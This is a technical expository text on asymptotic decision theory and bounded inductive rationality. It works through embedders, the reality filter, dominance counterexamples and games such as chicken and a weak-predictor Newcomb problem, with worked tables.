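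Abram Demski's *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* divides ADT into two algorithms. One of them, SADT, takes an embedder and a finite list of strategies. It inserts each strategy into the embedder, estimates the resulting utility, and imitates the strategy with the highest estimate. With the embedder that replaces both calls, SADT estimates 1,000,000 for "return 1" and 1,000 for "return 2", so it returns 1. The counterfactuals are well defined because the embedder that determines them is supplied to SADT.

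DDT has to find that function. It starts with a finite list of embedders, rules out those that disagree with the agent's actual results, and optimistically gives SADT the remaining embedder that predicts the highest utility. If that utility is available, the agent gets it. Otherwise, the agent receives less than the embedder predicted, which is evidence against the embedder at later steps.

### The 2018 algorithm

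As before, Eₜ stands for the inductor's expectations at step t, and Uₜ for the utility the agent actually receives. All utilities lie between 0 and 1. For an embedder F, the utility of agent a in F at step t is Fₜ(a). This utility may be random, but a computation must be able to approximate its distribution.

The write-up uses the name *argmax agent* for the part that does SADT's work. For a given embedder F, its action is

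am(F)ₜ = the action at step t of the listed strategy a with the highest Eₜ(Fₜ(a))

Running F may take far longer than the agent has, but the agent only needs the inductor's estimate of the result. The strategies must be computable so that the argmax agent can reproduce what they do.

The *reality filter* tests an embedder on the ADT agent itself:

gapₜ(F) = | Eₜ(Fₜ(ADT)) − Eₜ(Uₜ) |

Rₜ(F) = 1 − gapₜ(F)/δₜ if the gap is below δₜ, and 0 otherwise

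The tolerances δₜ are a fixed sequence of positive numbers that tends to 0. The write-up states the test as "the gap is below δₜ" and applies the continuous indicator function of Garrabrant and colleagues, which replaces the jump between yes and no with a slope. Using δₜ as both the threshold and the width of the slope gives the formula above. An embedder therefore passes fully only if its gap is zero or very small compared with δₜ.

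The ADT agent's own program appears in the filter. The program can refer to its own source code by a standard programming trick. The inductor assigns expectations to what that code does without running it first.

Finally, the agent multiplies each embedder's filter value by the expected utility of the argmax agent in it:

scoreₜ(F) = Rₜ(F) · Eₜ(Fₜ(am(F)))

ADTₜ = am(F\*)ₜ, where F\* is the embedder with the highest score

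An embedder that fails the filter gets a score of 0, the lowest possible.

This design removes the problem that forced LIDT to explore. In the five-and-ten problem, the wealthy trader's bet on the 10 was void whenever the agent took the 5. ADT instead uses the price Eₜ(Fₜ("always take 10")). If F describes the problem correctly, running F on this strategy returns 1 whether or not the agent ever takes the 10, and a trader that bets on 0 loses its money when the calculation finishes. Because the agent evaluates a function at an action instead of conditioning on an event, it can get good estimates for actions it never takes.

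However, the designer must supply the function. The guarantees for ADT assume that the designer has put a correct model of the decision problem on the list, while LIDT needs no such model.

### Whether the true embedder passes

Suppose F is the true embedder, meaning that each Uₜ results from running Fₜ on the ADT agent with fresh random bits. For the filter to be useful, the inductor should come to expect the same utility from Fₜ(ADT) as from Uₜ. The write-up guarantees this by requiring *fast feedback*, which means that by step t + 1 the inductor must have learned an interval containing the true value of Uₜ. An interval is enough, whereas an exact value may have so many digits that traders cannot use it to settle their bets.

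With fast feedback, the write-up states the following theorem for the true embedder:

Eₜ(Fₜ(ADT)) − Eₜ(Uₜ) → 0

The proof adapts a trading strategy from Garrabrant and colleagues.

1. Suppose the price of Fₜ(ADT) exceeds the price of Uₜ by at least some fixed ε at infinitely many steps.
2. At these steps, a trader sells a small fraction of a share in Fₜ(ADT) and buys the same fraction of a share in Uₜ. It continues until it has traded one share of each in total, and has earned at least ε from the difference in price.
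3. On any one step the actual utility may be well above or below its average in F. Over many small trades these differences nearly cancel, by the law of large numbers, so the trader eventually owes at most about ε/2 more than it receives.
4. The trader keeps about half of ε, and others can repeat the strategy indefinitely. This would exploit the inductor, which is impossible by definition.

The same argument with the trades reversed covers the case where Uₜ has the higher price.

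The theorem doesn't show that the true embedder always ends up passing the filter, because the tolerance δₜ tends to 0 along with the gap. If the gap is 1/log t and δₜ is 1/t, the true embedder fails at every large t, although its predictions keep improving. The follow-up post *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) discusses this problem. Its author could not prove that the gap shrinks at any particular rate, suspected that the rate might be too slow for any computable bound, and admitted not having checked the underlying proof very thoroughly. The optimality theorem in that post therefore assumes that the true embedder passes.

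A constant tolerance δ would avoid the problem, since any gap that tends to 0 eventually falls below δ. But it would also admit false embedders whose errors are smaller than δ. A sequence of tolerances that shrinks slowly enough would exclude these without losing the true embedder, but nobody has given a rule for choosing one.

### An embedder that is too optimistic

Take an agent that repeatedly presses one of two buttons, with "always left" and "always right" as its strategies. Left pays 0.5 and right pays 0.2. The true embedder F has these payoffs. A false embedder G has higher ones:

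| Embedder | Always left | Always right | Strategy of the argmax agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| F (true) | 0.5 | 0.2 | always left |
| G (false) | 0.7 | 0.9 | always right |

Without the filter, ADT would use G forever, press right and get 0.2 each time. To see what the filter does, let p be the inductor's probability that ADT presses right, and suppose the theorem has taken effect, so F's gap is negligible. The expected actual utility is then 0.5 − 0.3p. In G, the ADT agent's expected utility is 0.7 + 0.2p, so G's gap is 0.2 + 0.5p, which is at least 0.2 whatever the agent does.

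F scores 0.5, and G scores 0.9 · (1 − (0.2 + 0.5p)/δₜ) as long as this is positive. As δₜ shrinks, the outcome changes:

| Tolerance δₜ | Embedder ADT uses | Presses right | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | G | always | 0.20 |
| 1 | sometimes F, sometimes G | on about 49% of steps | 0.35 |
| below 0.45 | F | never | 0.50 |

At δₜ = 1, G scores higher than F when p is below about 0.49, and F scores higher when p is above that. So the agent presses right exactly when the inductor assigns that action a low enough probability. The inductor's probability settles near the threshold, as it does for LIDT's exploration sentence. When δₜ is below 0.45, G scores lower than F for every value of p, and at δₜ = 0.2 it fails the filter completely.

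G is easy to reject because it is also wrong about the left button. Suppose we correct this, so that G assigns 0.5 to left, as F does, but still assigns 0.9 to right. Its gap is now 0.7p, which disappears as soon as the agent is sure to press left. G then passes the filter again, and its 0.9 beats F's 0.5. The agent presses right whenever the inductor's probability that it will do so is below about 0.63 · δₜ. It then gets 0.2 and goes back to pressing left.

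The filter therefore never rejects this version of G permanently, because it only checks predictions about the actions the ADT agent takes. The damage is small in this case, because as δₜ tends to 0, the agent presses right less and less often and its average utility approaches 0.5. ADT has no exploration rule, but a false embedder of this kind makes it behave as if it explored at a rate that tends to zero.

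### One-boxing against a weak predictor

In ASP, LIDT ends up with about a thousand dollars per step instead of a million. Demski calls ADT's performance on this problem its main success.

The predictor's probability for action 1 determines most of the payoff. The embedder that solves the problem inserts a strategy both into the choice and into the sentence whose probability the predictor estimates:

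Fₜ(a) = 1,000,000 · P_g(t)(a takes action 1 at step t) + 1,000 · [a takes action 2 at step t]

Here P_g(t) is the inductor at the earlier stage g(t), as in the last section, and we can rescale the dollar amounts to lie between 0 and 1. ADT gets the million as follows.

1. The program "always take 1" visibly takes action 1. Even a weak predictor gives this a probability close to 1, so the strategy is worth about 1,000,000 in F.
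2. The program "always take 2" is equally transparent. Its probability of taking action 1 is close to 0, so it is worth about 1,000.
3. The argmax agent for F therefore copies "always take 1". The inductor learns this, and so does the predictor. The score of F approaches 1,000,000.
4. If ADT comes to use F, it also takes action 1 at every step. The predictor learns to expect this, and the actual payoff approaches 1,000,000.

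Unlike LIDT, ADT with F never compares the two actions under the same prediction, because inserting "always take 2" also changes the prediction. It also helps that ADT does not explore, because the predictor then has no unpredictable steps to allow for.

Demski considers and rejects the idea that this success depends on a mistake. The supposed mistake is ADT's assumption that if it copies another agent's strategy, it will get what that agent gets. A more realistic agent would notice, like LIDT, that two-boxing gains it 1,000 on the current step, and would end up with less. If this idea were right, making ADT more realistic would probably lose it the million. Demski's objection is that SADT only uses the counterfactuals it receives, and DDT is responsible for choosing the embedder.

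That choice is why the condition in step 4 matters. Suppose the list also contains an embedder H that inserts the strategy into the choice alone and leaves the ADT agent in the prediction. Let q be the predictor's probability that ADT takes action 1:

| Embedder | "Always take 1" | "Always take 2" |
|---|---|---|
| F (prediction and choice) | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000 |
| H (choice only) | 1,000,000 · q | 1,000,000 · q + 1,000 |

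When the ADT agent is in the slot, F and H both return the actual utility, so the reality filter can't distinguish them and ADT uses the one with the higher expected utility. If ADT has been one-boxing reliably, q is close to 1 and H's expected utility is almost 1,001,000, so ADT uses H and two-boxes. If the predictor comes to expect two-boxing, q falls and ADT returns to F.

The scores are equal at q = 0.999. ADT takes action 1 when q is below this value and action 2 when q is above it, so the predictor's probability settles there. ADT then two-boxes on about 0.1% of steps, and its average payoff is about 999,000. Adding H to the list therefore stops ADT from always one-boxing and costs it roughly a thousand dollars per step, far less than LIDT loses. The loss is small because in this problem two-boxing adds only 1,000 to a possible million.

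### Hitchhikers, blackmail and mugging

The write-up also claims, with 90% confidence but no derivation, that the same feature lets ADT win on Parfit's hitchhiker and on XOR blackmail. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver who is good at predicting people will take the traveller to town only if the traveller will pay on arrival. Once in town, the traveller saves money by refusing. But with an embedder that replays the whole story, ADT compares the strategy "always pay", which gets the traveller to town, with "never pay", which leaves the traveller in the desert.

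XOR blackmail is the blackmail problem from the first section. A suitable embedder again replays the story, this time with "always pay" and "always refuse" inserted:

| | Always pay | Always refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No scandal | loses 100 million | loses nothing |
| Scandal | loses 150 million | loses 150 million |

Refusing is never worse, so the argmax agent refuses no matter how likely it thinks a scandal is, even after the message has arrived. Both solutions depend on ADT using the embedder that replays the story. An embedder that starts when the traveller is already in town would recommend refusing to pay, for the same reason that H recommends two-boxing.

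According to the write-up, replaying the story does not help with counterfactual mugging. In the version with a digit of π, inserting "always pay" changes Omega's prediction but not the digit. By the time the agent chooses, the inductor has already learned that the digit is even. The embedder therefore gives an expected loss of $10 for paying and nothing for refusing, so ADT refuses. In the hitchhiker problem, by contrast, the rescue depends on the strategy, so the embedder recalculates it even though the traveller has already learned of it.

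As a repair, the commenter who had helped invent ADT suggested using little computing power to choose a strategy before the digit is known, and then much more to run it. This is essentially policy selection, and the commenter conceded that it has the same weakness, since there is no canonical way to decide how much less computing power the first stage should have.

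## Whether asymptotic decision theory is optimal

With the right embedder on its list, ADT gets the million in ASP. The 2016 paper claimed much more than this. Say that agent a *dominates* agent b on an embedder F if

limsup (1/t) · [ (F₁(b) − F₁(a)) + … + (Fₜ(b) − Fₜ(a)) ] ≤ 0 as t → ∞

The bracket is b's total lead over a after t steps. Agent b may do better on infinitely many steps, as long as its average lead per step does not keep returning to some positive value. The paper's second theorem was that SADT, the part of ADT that picks a strategy for a given embedder, dominates every strategy on its list. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* gives a counterexample, and the attempts to replace the theorem again raise the question of which problems are fair.

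### The error in the dominance theorem

The theorem covered few problems to begin with. It required strategies to converge and embedders to be continuous, as in the last section, and it also required every embedder to give convergent payoffs to convergent strategies.

The proof puts strategies in the same class if their values agree in the limit. SADT chooses by a smoothed maximum, so it eventually puts all its probability on the best class. According to the proof, SADT's distribution therefore approaches that of the first strategy in this class, and by continuity SADT gets the same utility. But strategies with the same value can have different distributions, and a mixture of them need not have that value.

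A matching game shows the difference. The agent has two actions and gets 1 if it makes the same move as its opponent and 0 otherwise. The opponent chooses independently, with the same probabilities as the agent. An agent that takes the first action with probability p therefore expects

p² + (1 − p)²

Each constant strategy gets 1 per step. Because they are tied, the smoothed maximum mixes them equally, and SADT gets only 0.5 per step forever. The game meets all of the paper's conditions, since the payoff is continuous in p and both strategies are constant.

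Jessica Taylor, the commenter who had helped invent ADT, accepted that the proof was wrong but noted that something like it might still work. In this game, for example, SADT could add a small bonus to strategies near the top of its list and let the bonus shrink more slowly than the smoothing does. This would break the tie and earn SADT 1, but it wouldn't prove anything about other games.

The 2018 version of ADT succeeds in the matching game but fails on a different problem. In the matching game, its agents output one action, the embedder inserts that action for both players, and either action earns 1.

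### An evil problem for the argmax agent

The argmax agent, which replaces SADT in the 2018 version, has an evil problem related to those on which modal decision theories fail. The agent takes one of two boxes, one blank and one shiny. The predictor runs the argmax agent on this same problem and puts $1,000 in the box that the argmax agent does not take. The shiny box is itself worth $10. The listed strategies are "always take blank" and "always take shiny".

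Let q be the inductor's probability that the argmax agent takes the shiny box. Taking the blank box is then worth 1,000 · q, and taking the shiny one is worth 10 + 1,000 · (1 − q). If q is high, the blank box looks better and the agent takes it. If q is low, the agent takes the shiny box. So q settles where the two values are equal, at 0.505:

| The argmax agent takes | Share of steps | Blank box is worth | Shiny box is worth |
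|---|---|---|---|
| shiny | 50.5% | 1,000 | 10 |
| blank | 49.5% | 0 | 1,010 |
| Average | | 505 | 505 |

The argmax agent always takes the box without the $1,000. It gets 10 on 50.5% of steps and nothing on the rest, for an average of 5.05, while "always take blank" averages 505.

The 2018 write-up instead gives 50.25%, 502.5 and 5.025, which do not follow from its payoffs, though this does not affect the conclusion. The first two figures would be correct if the shiny box were worth $5, and the third is the wrong percentage multiplied by the correct $10.

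Experience doesn't correct the agent, because its estimates are accurate. After each step it can compute what the other box would have paid, and both boxes do average 505. The argmax agent gets far less because choosing a box moves the money to the other one. Any theory that treats the environment as a function and inserts actions into it can fail in the same way.

Taylor pointed out that the evil problem cannot be built against the 2016 version, whose claim concerned the limit of the agent's behaviour as a parameter tends to 0. That limit may be uncomputable, so an embedder could not run the limiting agent to predict it. The original theorem fails because of its smoothed maximum instead. The evil problem does show that dominance fails for the 2018 agent.

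### Embedders without regret

The evil problem is fair in the sense that agents taking the same box get the same payoff. To exclude it, the write-up proposes a stricter condition. With am(G) for the argmax agent of an embedder G, as before, F is *regret-free* if for every embedder G

liminf [ Eₜ(Fₜ(am(F))) − Eₜ(Fₜ(am(G))) ] ≥ 0 as t → ∞

Both terms are utilities in F. The condition means that, in the long run, an agent in F does not expect to do better by optimising for some other world G.

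For any listed strategy a, there is an embedder that rewards only the action a takes at each step, and its argmax agent copies a. So the argmax agent of a regret-free embedder expects to do at least as well in that embedder as each strategy on the list. This is close to what the failed theorem was supposed to prove, so the definition of "regret-free" assumes much of the conclusion.

The evil problem is not regret-free, because the argmax agent gets 5.05 and would get 505 if it optimised for a world that rewarded the blank box. The problem becomes regret-free if the embedder inserts the action into the prediction as well as the choice. The predictor then penalises whichever agent is choosing, so the blank box is always worth 0 and the shiny box 10, and no agent can do better than 10.

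This notion of fairness is flawed because it refers to the argmax agent. Suppose the predictor runs some other decision theory T and puts the $1,000 in the box T does not take. If the inductor can learn to predict T, the argmax agent gets the money every time and has no regret. The problem therefore counts as fair, even though it is rigged against T just as the original problem is rigged against the argmax agent.

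If fairness were defined separately for each agent, a problem could count as unfair because of the agent's own mistake. For example, the five-and-ten problem would be unfair relative to a program that always takes the five-dollar bill, because that program would do better by taking the ten.

### Conjecture 1

With regret-free embedders, the write-up states a weaker goal as Conjecture 1. Suppose every embedder on ADT's list is regret-free. Then ADT dominates am(F) on every listed embedder F for which

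liminf Rₜ(F) > 0

where Rₜ(F) is F's value under the reality filter. In other words, ADT should learn to do as well as the argmax agent in any embedder that the filter does not eventually reject.

The attempted proof is a money pump, a series of trades that would make an unlimited profit from the inductor. Let F be the true embedder, let its filter value tend to 1, and let V be its promise, Eₜ(Fₜ(am(F))). Suppose a false embedder G is infinitely often ahead of all others by a fixed margin ε, so that ADT predictably uses G. At each such step a trader makes four trades. Let f and g be the utilities that F and G will turn out to assign to ADT's action:

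| Trade | Money now | Payment later |
|---|---|---|
| sell a share in G(am(G)) | at least +(V + ε) | −g |
| buy a share in F(am(G)) | about −V at worst | +f |
| sell a share in F(ADT) | +u | −f |
| buy a share in G(ADT) | about −u | +g |

The first price is high because G is in the lead. The second is at most about V because F is regret-free. The last two nearly cancel, because both embedders pass the reality filter and so agree with the expected actual utility u. Since ADT copies am(G), the later payments cancel too, and the trader keeps about ε each time. No trader can do this to a logical inductor, so G cannot be in the lead infinitely often. (The inductor must also learn promptly which strategy ADT copied, because it judges traders by their worst possible result.)

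The argument needs the trader to know which embedder ADT will use. If several have nearly the same score, it doesn't. The natural remedy is to make the trades conditional, so that they are void unless ADT uses G. But then the trader sells its share in G(am(G)) at the conditional price

Eₜ(Gₜ(am(G)) | ADT uses G)

which may be much lower than the unconditional price that put G in the lead. An embedder can promise a high utility to its argmax agent and a low one to the same agent on the steps where ADT copies it. The write-up's author tried several more elaborate money pumps, and they all failed at this point.

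### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each either swerves or goes straight. Suppose swerving is worth 0.8 whatever the other driver does, and going straight is worth 1 if the other driver swerves and 0 if they crash. For some time, researchers set ADT aside because they believed it would crash into a copy of itself.

That belief came from an argument by Abram Demski in *Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, which considers three embedders for a game between two ADT agents:

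- Copy uses the inserted agent as both drivers.
- Spoofer uses the inserted agent as the first driver. The second is an ADT agent that believes it faces the inserted agent.
- Delusion also uses the inserted agent as the first driver, but the second is an ADT agent that believes it faces ADT, whoever is really there.

If r is the probability that the real ADT agent swerves, their payoffs are:

| Embedder | Always go straight | Always swerve |
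|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0 | 0.8 |
| Spoofer | 1 | 0.8 |
| Delusion | r | 0.8 |

Inserting the ADT agent itself recovers the real game in all three, so Demski concluded that all three pass the reality filter. ADT then uses the most optimistic one, Spoofer, and goes straight because it expects the other driver to see this and swerve. The other driver reasons in the same way, so each in effect believes that it moves first, and they crash.

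Demski blamed the reality filter, which he thought should test an embedder on the strategy ADT will end up copying as well as on the ADT agent. Spoofer would fail this test because it estimates a utility of 1 for going straight, while the agent actually gets 0. A commenter on the post wrote the idea as an equation, in which the embedder's estimates for the chosen strategy and for the agent must both equal the expected actual utility. The commenter thought this condition was necessary for reasonable counterfactuals but not obviously sufficient. Demski suspected that such a test might turn ADT into something like LIDT.

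The 2018 write-up replies that the existing filter already removes Spoofer. Suppose ADT converges to going straight. It then keeps crashing and getting 0, while Spoofer still predicts 1 for going straight, so Spoofer fails the filter. Copy recommends swerving, and so does Delusion, since r is now close to 0. ADT therefore swerves, which contradicts the assumption. According to the write-up, the earlier argument was wrong because it used the name "ADT" for two agents. Spoofer's second driver considers a single embedder, while the real opponent considers all three.

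This reply shows only that ADT does not settle on going straight. ADT cannot settle on always swerving either. Spoofer would then pass the filter again, because it correctly predicts 0.8 for swerving, and its prediction of 1 for going straight would lead the agent to stop swerving.

Taylor answered that the reply should insert agents instead of actions. Spoofer can read the code of whatever agent it receives. If it receives ADT, the second driver knows that it faces ADT, as in the real game, so the two utilities are provably equal and Spoofer passes. If it receives a program that never swerves, the second driver swerves and the program gets 1. ADT and this program may therefore get different utilities from Spoofer even if both go straight at every step.

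The 2016 paper's continuity condition rules out such an embedder, because it requires that agents that converge to the same action get the same utility. When the write-up's author raised this, Taylor agreed that the condition would eliminate her version of Spoofer. Whether ADT crashes into itself may therefore depend on whether its list can contain discontinuous embedders. The 2018 definition excludes them, because its embedders take only an action as input. ADT can still get the million in ASP under this restriction, because even a weak predictor learns to treat two programs alike if both provably take action 1 at every step.

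### Two promises of 0.81

Without Spoofer, chicken is still the best candidate counterexample to Conjecture 1. The write-up lists only two embedders, Copy and Delusion. It allows three strategies: "swerve", "straight", and one that uses a random number generator to swerve 90% of the time. The true environment is a game against the same ADT agent. Both embedders reproduce this environment when they receive ADT, so both pass the filter.

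In Copy, two drivers who each swerve with probability s, independently, expect

0.8 · s + (1 − s) · s

The maximum is 0.81, at s = 0.9, so the argmax agent for Copy uses the random number generator. In Delusion, swerving is worth 0.8 and going straight is worth r, the probability that ADT swerves. The argmax agent for Delusion therefore goes straight if r is above 0.8 and swerves if it is below. (The write-up applies the 0.8 to the probability of going straight, which reverses the roles of the two actions.)

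ADT cannot settle on either embedder:

1. If ADT predictably uses Copy, it swerves 90% of the time. Then r = 0.9, so Delusion promises 0.9 for going straight. This beats Copy's 0.81, and ADT switches to Delusion.
2. If ADT predictably uses Delusion, it goes straight whenever r is above 0.8 and swerves whenever r is below 0.8. So r settles at 0.8, and Delusion promises only 0.8. ADT switches to Copy.

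The inductor must therefore be unable to predict which embedder ADT will use, which requires the two promises to be equal, with r = 0.81. At this value, Delusion gives 0.81 for going straight, 0.8 for swerving and 0.801 for the random strategy, so its argmax agent always goes straight. ADT then swerves only on steps where it uses Copy, and on 90% of those, so it must use Copy on 90% of steps to make r equal to 0.81.

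| Embedder ADT uses | Share of steps | Promised utility | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 90% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Delusion | 10% | 0.81 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.81 | 0.729 |

Both drivers run the same program, so they use Delusion on the same steps and crash every time they do. The average of 0.729 is below what either embedder predicts and below the 0.8 that ADT could get by always swerving. The write-up expresses only moderate confidence that this is the only stable solution and gives no proof.

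For a counterexample, both embedders must also be regret-free, and nobody had shown this for Delusion. Delusion would not be regret-free if some other embedder led its argmax agent to swerve exactly when ADT uses Delusion and go straight otherwise, since that behaviour would earn 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.8 = 0.89 in Delusion. The inductor cannot predict when ADT uses Delusion, which suggests that no embedder does this. But ADT and any other argmax agent both calculate their choices from the inductor's current prices, so one cannot assume that those choices are uncorrelated.

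The write-up leaves Conjecture 1 open, but its author suspects that Delusion is regret-free and that the conjecture is false. The follow-up, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, calls chicken a counterexample but does not prove that Delusion is regret-free. The conjecture is therefore unproven and probably false. ADT does badly in chicken whether or not the game counts as fair, since it averages 0.729 where always swerving earns 0.8.

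### Testing an embedder on the steps when ADT uses it

Delusion survives because the reality filter checks only an average over everything ADT might do. In the comments, the write-up's author proposed checking each case separately. An embedder F now passes if the following sum over all listed embedders G is below the tolerance δₜ:

Σ Pₜ(ADT uses G) · | Eₜ(Fₜ(ADT) | ADT uses G) − Eₜ(Uₜ | ADT uses G) |

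Each term is multiplied by the probability of its condition, so the unreliable estimates for improbable conditions hardly count. Any two embedders that pass must agree on what ADT gets when it uses a given embedder, unless ADT almost never uses that embedder.

This still does not exclude Delusion. Given ADT as input, Copy and Delusion both correctly predict 0.81 on the steps when ADT uses Copy and 0 on the steps when it uses Delusion. Delusion's promise is wrong because Delusion inserts the action "straight" against an opponent that swerves 81% of the time, but the opponent never swerves when ADT acts on that promise.

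The follow-up adds a second filter to catch this. An embedder F must also keep the following quantity below a tolerance that tends to 0:

Pₜ(ADT uses F) · | Eₜ(Fₜ(am(F))) − Eₜ(Fₜ(ADT) | ADT uses F) |

The first expectation is causal in spirit, since it inserts an action and leaves the rest of F unchanged. The second is evidential, since it inserts the agent and conditions on what the agent does. The follow-up takes the comparison from Demski's work on when causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT) agree. Scoring embedders by the second expectation would let a wealthy trader keep a good embedder's price low forever, as in LIDT's five-and-ten problem.

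In chicken, Copy has a gap of 0. Delusion has a gap of 0.1 · (0.81 − 0) = 0.081, so it fails once the tolerance is small enough. ADT never stops using Delusion entirely, because if it did, the probability multiplying the difference would be 0, Delusion would pass, and its apparent utility of 0.9 would make it attractive again. But ADT can now use Delusion only at a rate that shrinks with the tolerance, so ADT's average utility approaches 0.81.

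### A repaired theorem

With both filters, the follow-up proves that ADT's average loss relative to am(F), the argmax agent for the true embedder F, tends to at most 0. It needs four conditions:

1. The average difference between the actual utility and the inductor's expectation of it tends to 0.
2. The same holds for the utility of am(F) in F.
3. F passes the improved reality filter.
4. F passes the filter that compares CDT with EDT.

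The theorem no longer requires embedders to be regret-free. Suppose the expected actual utility is infinitely often below F's promise by some fixed amount. An embedder that clearly fails a filter has a score of 0 and F does not, so if ADT were likely to use such an embedder on infinitely many of these steps, a trader could profit by betting that it won't. So on all but finitely many of these steps, every embedder G that ADT is likely to use passes both filters. The first filter ensures that the actual utility on the steps when ADT uses G is about what G predicts for ADT on those steps. The second ensures that this prediction is about equal to G's promise. ADT uses G only if G promises at least about as much as F, so the expected actual utility is at least about F's promise, which contradicts the assumption.

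The result depends heavily on its conditions. The first is more plausible than the second, since the inductor receives each actual utility promptly, but the follow-up can derive it only for a modified inductor that gives traders their own worst-case losses. The second can fail if the inductor gets little feedback on what am(F) would have earned. The third is uncertain because the true embedder's error may shrink more slowly than the tolerance. The fourth is false for some accurate embedders, such as Delusion, though according to the follow-up, another equally accurate embedder satisfies it in the known examples, such as Copy in chicken.

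The list of embedders must also be finite. In an example from the 2018 write-up, a button always gives an electric shock. Suppose the list contains, for every n, an embedder in which the button gives n shocks and then a utility of 1 forever. After each shock, there is still an embedder in which the next press gives a utility of 1, so an optimistic agent never stops pressing. A commenter suggested penalising more complex embedders. With a fixed penalty, the agent would stop after finitely many shocks, but it could also reject a true embedder because it is complex.

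One could instead let a finite list grow slowly, but the follow-up finds that its proof does not carry over directly. The errors that the filters tolerate add up over the list, so if the list gains one embedder per step, the tolerances must shrink faster than 1/t. The faster they shrink, the more likely they are to exclude the true embedder. A trader can also earn less from each bad embedder as the list grows, so its total profit might stay finite. In that case, the argument that bad embedders eventually disappear fails.

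### What the repair costs

In a comment under the follow-up, Demski objected that matching the argmax agent is a poor standard, because other agents may do better. The evil problem is an example. If its true embedder is the only one on the list, ADT is the argmax agent, so it has no regret in the theorem's sense. But it gets 5.05 per step, while "always take blank" gets 505.

Demski also knew of no example in which the repaired ADT does better than LIDT, and he gave a reason. The embedder that assigns each action LIDT's own estimate passes both filters. Any other embedder that passes must agree with this one about the action it recommends, at least if ADT uses it often. Its estimate for that action therefore cannot be higher than LIDT's estimate for the best action, so optimism does not lead ADT to choose it over LIDT's.

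This matters most for ASP, where ADT's advantage over LIDT was largest. The last section considered two embedders for that problem. F inserts the strategy into both the prediction and the choice, while H inserts it into the choice alone, and H's values are LIDT's estimates. With both on the list, the original ADT averages about $999,000. To see what the repaired version gets, let q be the share of steps on which ADT uses F and takes action 1, and assume that the predictor and the inductor both learn this share but cannot predict the individual steps. H has no gap under the new filter. F promises $1,000,000, but on the steps when ADT uses it the agent gets only 1,000,000 · q, so F's gap is 1,000,000 · q · (1 − q):

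| q | F promises | H promises | F's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 999 |
| 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 501,000 | 250,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 11,000 | 9,900 |

Once the tolerance has shrunk to the equivalent of $100, F fails at all three values. F passes only if ADT uses it almost always or almost never. If ADT uses F almost always, the predicted payoff under H is nearly $1,001,000, so ADT moves to H and q falls until it reaches about 1 step in 10,000, where F passes again. ADT then two-boxes on nearly every step and averages about $1,100. It loses almost the whole million in ASP because of the same filter that stops it from crashing into itself in chicken.

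## Bounded inductive rationality: following hypotheses that keep their promises

Modal UDT, LIDT and ADT all need a value for actions the agent does not take. Modal UDT gets it from proofs, LIDT from conditional expectations and ADT from embedders. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) instead propose a criterion that considers only what the agent chose, what reward it expected and what reward it received. They call an agent that meets this criterion a *boundedly rational inductive agent* (BRIA).

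### The criterion

In each round t, the agent sees a finite set of options, chooses one, and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The reward may depend on the agent's code, and the options in later rounds may depend on earlier choices. The rewards of the other options are undefined.

The agent also states an estimate eₜ of its reward. A *hypothesis* has the same form as an agent. In each round it recommends an option and promises a reward hₜ. The criterion is relative to a class of hypotheses, usually the *efficiently computable* ones, whose running time in round t is at most a constant multiple of some function g(t).

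A BRIA must not overestimate its rewards in the long run:

limsup (1/T) · [ (e₁ − r₁) + … + (e_T − r_T) ] ≤ 0 as T → ∞

This requirement alone is weak, since an agent can always take the worst option and expect nothing. The rest of the criterion concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent expects. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis in round t if hₜ > eₜ. A *test set* M for the hypothesis is a set of rounds in which the agent took the option it recommended, and its *record* up to round T is

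Σ (rₜ − hₜ), over the rounds t ≤ T in M

The agent *covers* a hypothesis if the agent rejects it only finitely often, or if the hypothesis's record tends to −∞ along the rounds in which the agent rejects it. A BRIA must cover every hypothesis in the class. It can ignore a hypothesis that promises no more than the agent already expects. It must keep testing one that promises more, and may keep rejecting it only if the shortfalls add up without limit.

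In the five-and-ten problem, the 5 is worth 0.5 and the 10 is worth 1, as before. The hypothesis "take the 10, promise 1" has a record of 0 on every test set, so a BRIA can reject it only finitely often, and from some round on the agent's estimate is 1. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must approach 1, so it takes the 10 on all but a vanishing share of rounds. A wealthy trader could keep LIDT away from the 10 by betting that it was worth nothing, but in a BRIA a hypothesis with a low promise cannot block one with a higher promise.

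Oesterheld and colleagues use a harder example, the Simplified Adversarial Offer. One option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this round, and 0 otherwise. If an agent knew both values and took the better one, its choice would make what it knew false, so no logically omniscient agent can follow the standard theory here. A BRIA learns to take the first option, because the second pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, while the hypothesis that recommends the first and promises 0.5 always keeps its promise.

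### An auction for control of the agent

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by having the hypotheses bid for control with virtual money. Each round has four steps:

1. Each hypothesis bids its promise or its wealth, whichever is lower.
2. The highest bidder wins. The agent takes the option it recommends and uses the bid as its own estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
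4. Every hypothesis receives an allowance.

Each hypothesis must receive an infinite total allowance over time, while the average amount handed out per round tends to 0. One suitable rule gives the i-th hypothesis 1/(n · i²) in round n.

For example, consider two hypotheses, Boaster and Steady. Boaster promises 0.9 but recommends an option that always yields 0.2. Steady promises 0.6 and recommends an option that always yields 0.6. Each starts with a wealth of 1 and gets an allowance of 0.1/n in round n.

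| Round | Boaster's wealth | Boaster's bid | Steady's bid | Winner | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.600 | Boaster | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.600 | Steady | 0.6 |
| 11 | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.600 | Steady | 0.6 |
| 12 | 0.602 | 0.602 | 0.600 | Boaster | 0.2 |
| 13 | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.600 | Steady | 0.6 |
| 629 | just over 0.600 | just over 0.600 | 0.600 | Boaster | 0.2 |

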